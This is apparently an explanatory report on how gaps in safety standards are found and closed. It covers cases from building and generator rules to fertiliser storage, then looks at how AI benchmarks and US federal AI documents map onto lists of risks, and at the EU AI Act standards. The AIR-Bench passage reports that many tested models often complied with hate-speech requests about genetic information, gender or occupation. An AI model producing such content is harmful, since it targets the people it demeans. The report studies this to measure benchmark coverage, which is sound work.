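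The phrase "filler material" in the cladding guidance used at Grenfell Tower should have failed criterion 1.2.14. Criterion 1.2.17 could have exposed the flaw in the old dresser test, which any laboratory could repeat but which used an empty dresser on a hard floor. However, the assessor would have had to know how children use dressers, and could not have learned that from the word "suitable".

Criterion 1.2.18 favours requirements for results over requirements for company procedures. This preference fits awkwardly with a law that requires a management system, as the AI Act does.

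According to slides from CEN-CENELEC (2023), an assessment of "lack of compliance" is no reason to reject a standard if the committee supplies tracked changes or a table showing how it addressed the problems. This is sensible if someone checks the changes, because automatic rejection would restart the whole procedure for even a small correction.

The European Commission makes the final decision. It can publish the standard's reference, refuse to, or publish it with a notice that limits the presumption of conformity, for example by excluding a clause. The Commission's *OJEU Citation EC Checklist* tells officials to identify shortfalls before publication instead of relying on later objections, which are mainly for member states and the European Parliament.

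### Hazards in neither the law nor the records

The American staff who assessed crib mattresses took their list of hazards from past incidents, while a committee filling in a European annex takes its list from the law. Neither group has a reason to look for a clause that covers a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone and that the legislature didn't name.

Regulators can miss a hazard even when their records contain evidence of it. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission assessed the standard for inclined sleepers in 2017, it already had reports of deaths in them, but it had not yet attributed those deaths to the slope.

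Broad legal requirements ought to help, because a duty to reduce every risk as far as possible includes risks that nobody has thought of. But a committee can fill in the annex by listing that duty beside a clause that tells manufacturers to identify and control hazards. The entry looks complete even if no manufacturer using the clause would find the new hazard.

Experiments can reveal problems that regulators would miss by only comparing a standard with existing law. Before 2010, American law required at least 65% of the dust in a coal mine's fresh-air tunnels to be incombustible. Government researchers measured the dust in working mines and set off explosions in an experimental one. They found that modern machines produced finer coal dust, which explodes more readily, and recommended raising the requirement to 80%. An official who only checked that a standard matched the old law could have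 approved 65% without learning that it was too low.

The mine agency imposed the new limit in September 2010, five months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Coal dust had been killing miners for more than a century, so the researchers knew what to test. With a new technology, a regulator may have to work out what could go wrong before it can design a test.

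## How can an auditor measure how much of a hazard a standard covers?

The staff who reviewed the crib mattress standard rated its clauses adequate or inadequate, one hazard at a time. These ratings help a committee fix its text, but they don't measure how much harm the standard as a whole would prevent. To measure that, an auditor needs a list of hazards, the amount of harm each one causes, and an estimate of how much of that harm the standard would prevent if everyone followed it.

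### The steps of an audit

The auditor begins by listing hazards without opening the standard, because anyone who starts from its clauses will tend to list only the hazards they cover. Incident records show which hazards have already hurt people. In a hazard analysis, engineers look for others that haven't hurt anyone yet by going through a product part by part and asking how each part could fail and how people could misuse it. The auditor can also ask specialists for their judgement, preferably in writing and anonymously, so that they don't defer to the most senior person among them.

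All these sources can miss hazards. Records arrive late, as they did for crib mattresses. Hazard analysts may inherit assumptions, as the team at Anacortes did when it took the choice of steel for granted. Specialists with the same training may all overlook the same thing.

If two teams list hazards separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, the total is about 30. Together the teams have listed 25, so about five are missing. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate is probably too low for hazards, because both teams tend to find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones.

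The auditor then builds a coverage matrix, with a row for each hazard and columns for scope, applicability, requirement, wording and test. The mapping annex of a European harmonised standard is a simpler table of this kind, but its rows come from the law. Each cell should contain a clause number and the words that justify the answer, so that others can check it. The auditor should complete each row even after a "no", because the standard may have a second fault, as the fuel gas code did.

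Two people should fill in the matrix separately, as in the two-assessor test, and the auditor should report their agreement for each column, because a single figure for the whole matrix would hide where they disagree. They may agree on nearly every question of scope, which often takes only a careful reading of one clause, but disagree on half of the tests, which take engineering judgement. Cohen's kappa is a suitable measure of agreement for the yes-or-no columns. For an estimate such as "this clause would prevent 60% of the deaths", the auditor should publish both scorers' numbers rather than an average.

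Finally, a designer tries to create a product that meets every clause of the standard and is still dangerous. The designer should follow the text to the letter, spend as little as possible and assume ordinary users. One example is the imaginary dresser that could pass tests of each condition separately and still fall on a child. A single such design proves that the standard has a gap, but doesn't show how many dangerous products would reach the shops. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there is no gap, since a more inventive designer might have succeeded. The auditor should also ask whether a manufacturer could sell the dangerous design at a profit, or already does.

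### From a matrix to a number

With enough information, an auditor can turn the matrix into a single figure. The following formula is an illustration and not a published method:

*Covered share = sum of (harm from each hazard × fraction that compliance would prevent) ÷ total harm*

Take an invented standard for portable electric heaters, which cause 100 deaths a year.

| Cause of death | Deaths | What the standard offers | Fraction prevented by compliance | Deaths prevented |
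|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heater tips over and starts a fire | 40 | A cut-off switch, with a realistic test | 90% | 36 |
| Bedding touches the hot front | 30 | In scope, but no requirement | 0% | 0 |
| The heater starts a fire in a tent | 20 | The scope clause excludes camping equipment | 0% | 0 |
| The power cord overheats | 10 | The cord must be "adequate", an undefined term | 0 to 80% | 0 to 8 |
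| Total | 100 | | | 36 to 44 |

The standard covers 36% to 44% of the harm. An auditor who only counted the hazards with a clause would report 50%, since two of the four have one. If tip-overs had caused 4 deaths and bedding 66, the auditor would still report 50%, but the same two clauses would have covered only 4% to 12% of the harm.

The range comes entirely from the word "adequate". If manufacturers read it strictly, they would prevent 8 of the 10 deaths from overheated cords, and if they read it loosely, they would prevent none. The auditor should report the full range, because choosing the midpoint would suggest that someone knows how manufacturers will read the word.

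The committee can also use the calculation to set priorities. A strict definition of "adequate" would prevent at most 8 more deaths, while a requirement that stopped 90% of the bedding fires would prevent 27. The committee might still define "adequate" first, because that takes one sentence and the bedding problem may need a new kind of heater.

Two of the inputs may be wrong. The 90% for tip-overs is an estimate, and if the true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, the covered share is between 28% and 46%. The total may also be too low. If the heaters cause another 25 deaths a year in some way that nobody has listed, the standard covers only 29% to 35% of the harm, and the matrix would not show it.

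The formula assumes that everyone bound by the standard follows it. If only 90% of heaters comply, and the rest cause as much harm as heaters did before the standard, the standard prevents 32.4% to 39.6% of the deaths. An auditor should report this figure separately from the covered share, because inspectors can raise compliance, but raising the covered share takes a better-written standard or a law that binds more people.

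### Simulated deaths under two generator standards

The fraction that compliance would prevent is usually a guess. For two American standards on portable generators, government researchers calculated it.

People use these generators during power cuts, and most of them burn petrol. The engine emits carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no colour or smell, hundreds of times as fast as a petrol car does. *Supplemental Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (Vice and Little, 2023), a draft rule from lawyers at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), counts at least 1,332 deaths from 2004 to 2021, or about 74 a year. Typically, somebody had run a generator in an enclosed space, such as a garage or basement, or outdoors beside an open door or window.

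In 2018 two private bodies, the Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA) and Underwriters Laboratories (UL), added protection against carbon monoxide poisoning to their generator standards, G300 and UL 2201. Both standards require a sensor that switches the generator off when carbon monoxide builds up around it. Only UL 2201 limits how much carbon monoxide the engine may emit. G300 requires a red indication after a shut-off and a label with instructions to move the generator outdoors.

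Emmerich, Polidoro and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation of Residential CO Exposures from Portable Generators*, described how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and CPSC staff compared the two standards:

1. The researchers took computer models of 37 houses and 3 detached garages, which represented many of the fatal incidents in the agency's records.
2. They placed a generator in the building and varied its size, the ventilation and the weather. They also varied what the user did after a shut-off.
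3. NIST's software treated each building as a set of connected spaces and calculated how air and carbon monoxide moved between them through doors and leaks.
4. From the gas in each room, they calculated how much of an occupant's haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, the carbon monoxide would tie up.
5. They repeated this about 140,000 times, for ordinary generators and for generators that met each standard.

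CPSC staff then used the results to estimate how many of 511 recorded deaths each standard would have averted. CPSC (2022) published the answer.

| | PGMA G300, 2018 edition | UL 2201, 2018 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on emissions | None | 150 grams an hour |
| Shut-off limit, average over 10 minutes | 400 parts per million | 150 parts per million |
| Shut-off limit, single reading | 800 parts per million | 400 parts per million |
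| Deaths averted | Nearly 87% | Nearly 100% |
| Survivors who would need a hospital stay | 55 | 3 |
| Survivors treated and sent home | 34 | 22 |

Under G300, about 67 of the 511 people would still have died. Comparing deaths alone makes the two standards look closer than they are, because 89 of the survivors under G300 would have needed medical care, compared with 25 under UL 2201. An auditor can therefore run the formula once for deaths and once for injuries.

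This is partly because exposure continues after the engine shuts off. The gas stays in the house, and the amount bound to an occupant's blood keeps rising. Vice and Little report that in the vast majority of NIST's physical tests, this amount peaked hours after the generator had stopped.

The sensor's distance from the gas also matters, because the exhaust leaves the engine as a jet and the air downstream can hold far more carbon monoxide than the air above the generator, where the sensor is. The researchers' model originally assumed that gas spreads evenly through a room, so they adjusted it to account for this. If the gas takes an extra minute to reach the sensor, a generator that emits 1,500 grams an hour (an illustrative figure) would release another 25 grams in that minute. At the UL 2201 limit, it would release 2.5 grams.

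### What the manufacturers objected to

NIST and the CPSC published their plan in July 2019, before they had any results, and invited comments. Product Safety Letter (2019), a trade newsletter, counted 41 comments from the manufacturers' association. The comments covered outdoor use, air-handling systems, the position of doors and windows, the weather, where people put their generators and how they react to a shut-off. The association also wanted the CPSC to run the simulation on the emission limits the agency had proposed in 2016.

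It was reasonable to ask the agency to test every option on the same cases, especially since three of the report's five authors worked for the agency that had written one of the options. The point about users also matters, because somebody who restarts the generator in the same garage gets much less protection from G300 than somebody who reads the label and moves it outside. The simulations allowed for more than one reaction, so the 87% depends partly on how common staff assumed each reaction would be.

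Emmerich and colleagues acknowledged that their plan could not replicate every home and every use. In December 2022 they replaced the report with a revision. At the request of CPSC staff, the revision added simulations in some of the houses with UL 2201 generators that ran 15% longer. Checks like this show whether a result depends on one assumption.

The manufacturers' figure for their own standard is higher. *ANSI/PGMA G300 Revised Standard Reduces Carbon Monoxide Risks to Avoid Injuries*, an article in the building-trade magazine Walls & Ceilings, credits the sensors in G300 with a 99% reduction in deaths. But the claim applies only to generators running indoors "where CO accumulates around the generator", the conditions in which a sensor on the machine works best. It contradicts the 87% only if both figures come from the same cases and the same assumptions about users.

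The government's percentages may also apply only to enclosed spaces, because UL Standards & Engagement, the organisation behind UL 2201, describes the scenarios as based on fatal incidents there. Either standard may do less well when a generator runs outside an open window and most of the gas blows past the sensor.

The 87% applies to an edition of G300 that the association has since replaced. The new edition, approved in December 2023, has lower shut-off thresholds and should do better, but finding out how much better would take another simulation.

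### Where the generator rule stands

The CPSC need not defer to UL 2201, however good it is, if few firms are likely to follow it. The agency's 2022 market review found that few generators met UL 2201. More met G300, but most models or units did not.

A weaker standard that many firms follow can save more lives than a better one that few follow. If 30% of the generators in use met G300 and 5% met UL 2201 (both figures are invented), G300 would prevent about 26% of the deaths and UL 2201 about 5%.

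In April 2023 the Commission proposed a binding rule that combined shut-off requirements with emission limits consistent with UL 2201. Vice and Little's draft estimated that it would prevent nearly 72 deaths a year and bring more than $7 in benefits for every dollar of direct cost.

The rule is still not final, almost 20 years after the agency's first formal notice on generators in December 2006. CPSC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* lists it at the final rule stage. According to the statement, staff were considering whether the Commission should adopt the two industry standards, and planned to send the Commission a notice releasing the underlying data in May 2026. CPSC's *Federal Register Notices*, which covers 20 April to 6 August 2026, lists nothing on generators. As far as the record shows, the agency has not abandoned the proposal. CPSC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions*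 dropped four other proposals but not this one.

One alternative in the agency's statement would let manufacturers comply with either UL 2201 or the 2023 edition of G300. Firms would presumably choose whichever was cheaper, so the rule would guarantee only as much protection as the weaker standard provides. Even so, if the new G300 is at least as good as the old one, universal compliance with it would avert most of the deaths in the simulated cases, far more than two voluntary standards with low uptake can.

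### AI benchmarks set against a list of risks

Researchers have applied the matrix part of this audit to AI, but they have not yet calculated the harm prevented. An early example concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts or tasks for testing AI models. A developer can cite a good score as evidence of safety, much as it could cite compliance with a standard, although benchmarks are not consensus standards.

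Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, started from a list of risks called AIR 2024. Its compilers had extracted the risks by hand from 8 government regulations in the EU, the United States and China and from 16 company policies. The list has 314 specific risks, grouped into 45 broader categories. Zeng and colleagues checked which of the 45 categories each of three existing benchmarks addressed:

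- SALAD-Bench, which merged eight earlier benchmarks, addressed 32 (71%).
- HEx-PHI addressed 23 (51%).
- HarmBench, which concentrated on catastrophic risks, addressed 12 (27%).

None of the three included tests of automated decision-making, such as asking a model to approve or refuse a loan, even though regulators in all three jurisdictions had named it as a risk. They also didn't cover non-consensual nudity or unfair market practices.

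The mapping describes test sets from 2024 and is now out of date, but its method is still instructive. A list of hazards should come from outside the benchmarks it is used to check, and AIR 2024 did. However, it was based on regulations and company policies, so it could not include a danger that both had overlooked. The percentages also give every category equal weight, so a benchmark that omitted 13 trivial categories would score the same 71% as one that omitted the 13 most serious.

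A broad category can also hide differences inside it. Zeng and colleagues then built their own benchmark, with 5,694 prompts covering all 314 risks, and tested 22 models on it. Most of the models reliably refused to write hate speech about people's age, but many often complied when the target was genetic information, gender or occupation. A benchmark with prompts about age alone could have been counted as covering "hate speech".

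Zeng and colleagues report high agreement (a kappa of 0.86) between their automatic grader and human graders on the models' answers. This figure does not show whether two people would match the benchmarks to the 45 categories the same way.

### Federal AI documents set against expert ratings

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares 684 federal documents on AI with a survey from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to 24 AI risks. The documents date from January 2020 to January 2026 and include laws, executive orders, agency documents and bills that had not passed.

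A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every document on every risk and sector. A document got a 1 if it didn't mention the subject, a 2 if it gave the subject no more than a few sentences, and a 3, or "good coverage", if it described specific governance measures. The project chose this model after comparing several models with expert human reviewers on six documents, a small test for a classifier that produced all the data.

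Documents often named a risk and did little more. The following are some of the results.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Good coverage as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 40% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 | 39% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 33% |
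| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1 | 11% |

Of the 684 documents, nearly half mention security weaknesses, but only 11% describe measures against them in any detail. For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it cover it well.

Hung and colleagues compared expert ratings with document coverage by putting both on a scale from 0 to 1. They subtracted 1 from the experts' five-point rating and divided by 4, then subtracted the share of documents on the risk that also mention the sector. For fraud, finance had the top rating of 5, which becomes 1, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the difference is 1 − 0.20, or 0.80. Finance had the largest overall mismatch of any sector. Experts typically gave it the top rating for 17 of the 24 risks.

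These differences are useful only for ranking sectors. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every sector shows a shortfall, because not every document on fraud can be expected to mention banks, hospitals and hotels.

The second score, which adds the depth of coverage, can be higher than a sector's share of documents even when most of the coverage is superficial. It multiplies that share by an adjusted measure of depth and takes the square root. Finance's share is 0.20. If a quarter of the fraud documents that mention finance covered it well, the adjustment would raise the depth measure from 0.25 to 0.325, and the score would be the square root of 0.20 × 0.325, or about 0.25. The score may still be useful for ranking sectors, but readers should not treat it as a proportion.

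A document's mention of a hazard is weak evidence that it protects anyone. For example, a bill that warns of AI fraud against bank customers and orders an agency to study it would count as mentioning both fraud and finance. But the bill may never pass, and if it did, no bank or AI developer would have to do anything. A score of good coverage is better evidence because the document must describe actual measures, but the score doesn't show whether those measures bind anyone, whether they work, or whether outsiders could check that a developer had carried them out. In the coverage matrix, the score partly fills the requirements column and leaves the others empty.

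The lack of a mention also proves little, because the collection of documents generally leaves out laws that apply to everyone and don't refer to AI. A bank may be liable for an unlawful lending decision whether a clerk or a model made it. Finance and health care, which had the two largest mismatches once depth counted, are among the most heavily regulated parts of the American economy. Hung and colleagues suspect that AI creates problems there that general rules miss, such as decisions nobody can explain. To find out, an auditor would have to add the banking and medical rules to the matrix and go through the columns again.

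## Why do gaps last after adoption, and how are they closed?

Once a law cites a standard, closing a gap in the standard requires changing the law, the standard or both. The people who notice the gap often have no power to change either, so it can remain after they find it.

### The ammonium nitrate rule at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, which stored and sold fertiliser in West, Texas. About 20 minutes later the ammonium nitrate in the building exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and 3 members of the public and injured more than 260 people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016).

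OSHA already had a rule on storing ammonium nitrate, 29 CFR 1910.109(i), which dated from 1971. When Congress created OSHA, it let the agency turn existing consensus standards into law for a limited period without the usual public procedure. For ammonium nitrate, OSHA used the 1970 edition of a National Fire Protection Association code, NFPA 490. This power expired in the mid-1970s, and OSHA never adopted a later edition. Galassi's *Guidance on the Ammonium Nitrate Storage Requirements in 29 CFR 1910.109(i)* (2014) explains that the association issued the last edition of NFPA 490 in 2002, then withdrew the code and moved its contents into a broader one, NFPA 400.

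Galassi and the Board described several weaknesses in the rule.

| Subject | What the rule requires | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Storage bins | Wood is allowed if "protected against impregnation" by the fertiliser | A coating keeps fertiliser out of the wood, but coated wood still burns |
| Sprinklers | Only for more than 2,500 tons in bags | Loose fertiliser in bins needs none |
| Ventilation | It must be "adequate" | NFPA 490 gives no basis for designing it |
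| Approval of large stores | Someone must consider the fire and explosion hazards first | The text was meant for local officials, and OSHA has no power to approve buildings |

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the wooden bins probably helped the fire spread and contaminated the fertiliser, which made it easier to detonate. Fire detectors together with sprinklers or other fire suppression would probably have made the disaster less severe.

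West Fertilizer had not followed the old text, so the text alone doesn't explain the disaster. OSHA cited the company for nine serious violations of the rule, including untreated wooden bins and inadequate ventilation, and the company settled without admitting them. The Board found no evidence that ammonium nitrate had ever detonated at an American site that complied with the rule, but it thought the explosion might have happened even with treated bins.

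An up-to-date citation might not have prevented the explosion either. The Board wants OSHA to adopt provisions like those in the 2016 edition of NFPA 400, but the association wrote some of them in response to West. Even a federal rule that followed every new edition would still have lacked those provisions in April 2013.

Few people in the fertiliser trade seem to have known about the rule, which OSHA had put in the middle of a regulation called "Explosives and Blasting Agents". In 1997 a lawyer for the Fertilizer Institute, a trade association, wrongly told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the regulation did not apply to ammonium nitrate sites unless they also handled explosives. The Board found 19 inspections between 1974 and 1999 in which OSHA cited a site under the rule, and none from then until the explosion.

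OSHA's process safety rule could have provided a second layer of protection, but ammonium nitrate is not on its list of hazardous chemicals. OSHA considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave up because of "resource constraints and other priorities". Listing it would not have been enough to bring West Fertilizer under the rule, because OSHA at the time exempted any site that earned more than half its income from selling directly to end users, and West Fertilizer earned that much from selling to farmers. OSHA narrowed the exemption in July 2015.

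### What it costs to replace an old edition

The Board asked OSHA either to add fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate to the process safety list or to revise the storage rule (Occupational Health & Safety, 2016). It also asked for targeted inspections in the regions with many similar sites. According to ISHN's *Chemical Safety Board wraps up investigation into 2013 West Fertilizer blast*, existing sites would gradually have to replace wooden bins with ones that don't burn. That could be expensive because, as Galassi noted, employers build their bins almost exclusively from wood. The Board counted 1,351 American sites that stored enough ammonium nitrate to have to report it to the Department of Homeland Security.

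Galassi's guidance to inspectors was an easier measure. It stated, for example, that open doors and windows do not count as adequate ventilation, and it listed acceptable coatings for wood. But guidance can only interpret the rule, so it could not ban wooden bins or require sprinklers for loose fertiliser. OSHA's *Fertilizer Industry Guidance on Storage and Use of Ammonium Nitrate* lists the 1971 rule among the agency's regulations and NFPA 400 only as a further resource.

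Agencies can also reverse their rules. The EPA has revised its own rule on chemical accidents under every administration since the explosion. According to Mondaq's *From West, Texas, To Washington, DC* (2026), Democratic administrations tightened it and Republican ones loosened it. Many requirements of the 2024 version do not apply until 2027, and in February 2026 the agency proposed to undo some of them before they take effect.

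Other American agencies have kept old editions in force. ASTM and two other standards bodies listed many examples in a court filing. In 2005 federal housing rules still cited ASTM's 1977 specification for structural steel and its 1979 specification for high-strength bolts. A 2009 transport rule cited a 1978 specification for steel plates and directed readers to a library in New York for editions no longer in print. The examples come from a lawsuit, so we can't tell from them how common the practice is. An old edition becomes a problem when the hazard changes or engineers learn something new about it. Otherwise it may still be safe, since a bolt that was strong enough in 1979 may be strong enough now.

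### Automatic updating for children's products

The 2008 statute on durable baby products reverses the default. ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission when it revises a standard that the agency has made binding. The revision becomes law 180 days later unless the agency decides within 90 days that it does not improve safety.

In December 2025, for example, the agency moved its bassinet rule from ASTM's 2013 edition to the 2025 edition, according to the law blog Retail Consumer Products Law. The change was to take effect on 21 February 2026 unless the agency received a significant adverse comment by 11 January. The new edition covers replacement mattresses sold separately, which could leave dangerous gaps if they didn't fit. It also limits sideways tilt to seven degrees for every bassinet, where the old limit applied only to those that rock. In 2013 the agency had to attach its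 own corrections to ASTM's text, but this time its staff helped revise the text and the agency adopted it unchanged.

Automatic updating makes it easier to adopt improvements but harder to stop mistakes. An agency normally has to justify changing the law, but under this statute it has three months to justify rejecting a revision, or the revision is adopted. An overworked agency might let through a revision it would never have proposed. The procedure also changes nothing until ASTM submits a revision that the agency accepts, and the 2013 edition of the bassinet standard was in force for nearly twelve years.

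Automatic updating also raises a constitutional question. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and Congress may leave details to an agency. But in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let private coal producers and miners set binding terms for the rest of their industry. A statute that made every future ASTM edition binding would raise the same objection, because committee members, some of them employed by manufacturers, could write legal duties without a public official's approval and without giving the public a right to comment.

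The usual defence of letting revised standards become law is that the agency can reject them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a private company's role in running a federal telephone subsidy because the agency kept the final decision. The baby-product procedure looks defensible on that reasoning, especially when the agency reviews a revision and invites comments, as it did for bassinets. The defence would be weaker if revisions regularly became law because nobody at the agency had read them.

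### When a country may not fill the gap itself

Germany used to require extra tests and a national "Ü" mark for some construction products that already had the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. The European Commission argued that the extra tests created barriers to trade, according to KHL's *Court rules against Germany*. Germany lost in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-100/13* (2014). The judgment concerned three groups of products under an old directive, but BFT International's *ECJ judgement on C-100/13* explained that it would also apply under the regulation that had replaced the directive.

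The Commission reasonably argued that if all 27 member states could add their own tests, a manufacturer would gain little from meeting the common standard.

A government or the European Parliament can lodge a *formal objection* if it finds a dangerous omission in a standard, but consumer groups cannot. After an objection, the Commission may keep the standard's reference in the Official Journal, with or without a restriction, or withdraw it.

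Germany tried this with EN 14904, the standard for indoor sports floors, which CEN had adopted in March 2006. It has clauses on only two dangerous substances, formaldehyde and the preservative pentachlorophenol. For all others, a note referred manufacturers to any national laws that applied. Germany was particularly concerned about volatile organic compounds, chemicals that evaporate into indoor air, some of them harmful. After the 2014 judgment, it could no longer rely on national law to control them in the way the note provided for.

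On 21 August 2015 Germany asked the European Commission to withdraw the reference to EN 14904 or at least exclude the note. It hoped that excluding the note would let member states set their own rules on the missing substances. In *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/145*, dated 25 January 2017, the Commission agreed that the standard did not provide the test methods the law required. It excluded the note and kept the rest of the standard, but ruled that member states still could not add their own tests because the EU's system for construction products was meant to be complete.

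Germany had therefore won its argument about the note but gained no power over the emissions. It sued over this decision and a similar one on EN 14342, the standard for wood flooring. According to the German Environment Ministry's *Construction products*, builders fitting floors in gymnasiums or nurseries could no longer check whether the floors gave off harmful substances. The General Court ruled on 10 April 2019 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Sprawa T-229/17*, 2019), dismissing Germany's case more than three and a half years after the objection (EUWID, *ECG confirms European harmonisation of standards*, 2019).

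The formal objection seems better suited to removing a bad clause than to adding a missing one. When a test is missing, the Commission can withdraw the whole standard, including the parts that work, or wait for a committee to write the test. Germany has partly worked around this with an interim arrangement, described by its environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, in which additional technical documentation may cover characteristics that the standard omits.

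Someone harmed because of the gap would also struggle to get compensation from the EU. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* finds no direct EU liability for the standards, so a claim would have to concern the Commission's conduct, such as its decision on an objection.

The Commission can act faster on consumer products. In the 2000s, small, powerful magnets were coming loose from toys. If a child swallows two, they can attract each other through the walls of the bowel and perforate it. The European toy standard, EN 71-1, did not address this danger. In April 2008, while CEN was revising the standard, the Commission adopted Decision 2008/329/EC, which made member states require a warning on magnetic toys. The measure was temporary, because the law on general product safety allowed such decisions for only a year at a time. It was quicker than waiting for the new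 standard, but a toy with a loose magnet could stay on sale as long as it carried a warning, which the toddlers most likely to swallow the magnet couldn't read.

### Who takes part in the committees

A committee is less likely to close a gap if none of its members represent the people the gap harms. There is little evidence for critics' claim that industry dominates European committees. The online platform that CEN's committees use shows only one affiliation for each expert, the national standards body that appointed them, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The European Commission cites an internal questionnaire in which industry was in the minority on the much-criticised AI committee.

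Counting experts would not measure their influence, because a consumer representative who follows twenty committees part-time has less effect on each than an engineer whose employer pays them to work full-time on one.

The EU tries to balance this with grants, which the European Commission gives as yearly averages for work on all kinds of standards:

- Small Business Standards (SBS), for small firms: €1.65 million
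- ANEC, for consumers: €1.37 million
- ECOS, for environmental groups: €833,000
- ETUC, for trade unions: €366,000

Consumer groups, environmental groups and trade unions together receive about €2.6 million a year, for a system with some 27,000 European standards. In a 2025 evaluation, the Commission concluded that EU funding covers most of these organisations' costs. But that finding covers only the work they do, not the committees they stay out of for lack of money. The Commission also reported that they still found participation difficult because projects last so long and cost so much to follow. They also complained of fragmented participation at national level, which matters because national standards bodies cast the votes in CEN, so a consumer group may have to persuade them one at a time.

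The Commission defends the standards bodies by arguing that industry should have a central role, because turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes specialised knowledge and companies are the main users of the result. Anyone can also comment on a draft during the public enquiry. The point about knowledge is fair, and manufacturers do not always resist wider rules. Their trade association supported the 2025 bassinet standard, for example. But being able to comment does little for a group that can't afford an engineer to read the draft, and the committee still decides what to do with the comments.

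### Who can read the text

Outsiders can't look for gaps in a standard they can't read. Standards bodies own the copyright and usually charge for copies, even when the standard has legal force. For example, the full text of the 2025 bassinet standard is behind ASTM's paywall.

Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit, challenged this by posting online standards that regulators had incorporated into law. ASTM, the National Fire Protection Association and a society of heating and refrigeration engineers sued it for copyright infringement in 2013. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington told the trial judge to consider the standards one by one.

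In their later filing, ASTM and the other plaintiffs argued that Public.Resource.Org had not shown which parts of the standards were "essential to complying with any legal duty". They also pointed out that the group had sometimes posted a different edition from the one cited in the regulation. The difference matters when checking whether the law covers a hazard, because a newer edition may contain a safeguard that the law does not require.

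In September 2023 the appeals court ruled for Public.Resource.Org, holding that posting incorporated standards for non-commercial purposes was "fair use", an exception to copyright. The ruling lets others share the text but does not require ASTM to provide it for free.

The European case concerned a request to see the Commission's copies of several harmonised standards, mostly on toys. On 5 March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, the Court of Justice held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them because they were part of EU law. The Commission now accepts that it must disclose such standards.

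According to the European Commission, this duty begins only when the Official Journal cites a standard. Before then, the Commission refuses to release drafts and minutes because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Someone who misses the public enquiry may therefore not see a gap until the standard has legal force, when only a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection.

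Free access could also make it harder for small organisations to take part. Standards bodies use sales to pay for their work, and if they lost that income they might charge more for membership. The American appeals court considered the possible loss of sales but found the evidence inconclusive.

### General safety duties

A law can also impose a broad duty of safety that applies when no specific standard does, as the American general duty clause does. After Kleen Energy, OSHA preferred this clause to a ban on gas blows. The agency also uses it against heat, for which it proposed a standard in August 2024 that has stalled. According to the National Law Review's *OSHA Revives National Emphasis Program for Heat-Related Illness* (2026), OSHA can still cite employers under the clause. Heat accounted for 6% of federal workplace safety inspections over the previous five years.

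Heat cases take more work than enforcing a fixed limit. Before drafting a citation, inspectors must record the day's heat index, humidity, wind speed and any official warnings, and connect them to the work people were doing. OSHA's instructions list possible precautions, such as shade, water and rest breaks, but employers must work out which combination is enough.

A weak standard can also limit the general duty. Under OSHA's regulations, an employer that complies with a specific standard has also met the general duty for whatever that standard covers. A fertiliser company that coated its wooden bins as the 1971 rule requires could therefore argue that it had met its legal duty on the bins, even though they would still burn. In a 1987 case involving the tank maker General Dynamics, the federal appeals court in Washington recognised an exception for employers who know that a standard does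 not protect their workers. To use that exception against the fertiliser company, OSHA would have to prove that the company knew the standard was inadequate.

Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has imposed a general duty on firms to sell consumers only safe products. The duty covers risks that more specific EU laws leave out, but it does not protect workers from industrial equipment.

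General duties are least useful against new hazards. The American general duty clause covers only hazards that the employer or its industry recognises, and a company can't easily be at fault for ignoring a danger that no one has identified.

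## Do the European AI standards cover what the AI Act requires?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets specific requirements instead of relying on a general duty of safety. Its strictest requirements, for "high-risk" AI systems, are broadly worded and leave the detail to harmonised standards. By early December 2026 the Commission had cited one such standard, on how companies manage their compliance, but none on the accuracy of a system, the data used to build it or the people who supervise it.

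### What the Act demands and which drafts answer it

The Act has two groups of high-risk systems, as the National Law Review explains. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

Most duties fall on the *provider*, the firm that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

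CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write the AI standards. The table matches the committee's documents to the Act. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Article | What the provider must do | JTC 21 document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Find, reduce and keep reviewing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | prEN 18228, on risk management | No citation reported |
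| 10 | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and check it for bias | prEN 18284, on datasets, and prEN 18283, on bias | No citation reported |
| 11 | Write technical documentation | No separate draft; an annex to the Act lists the contents | None |
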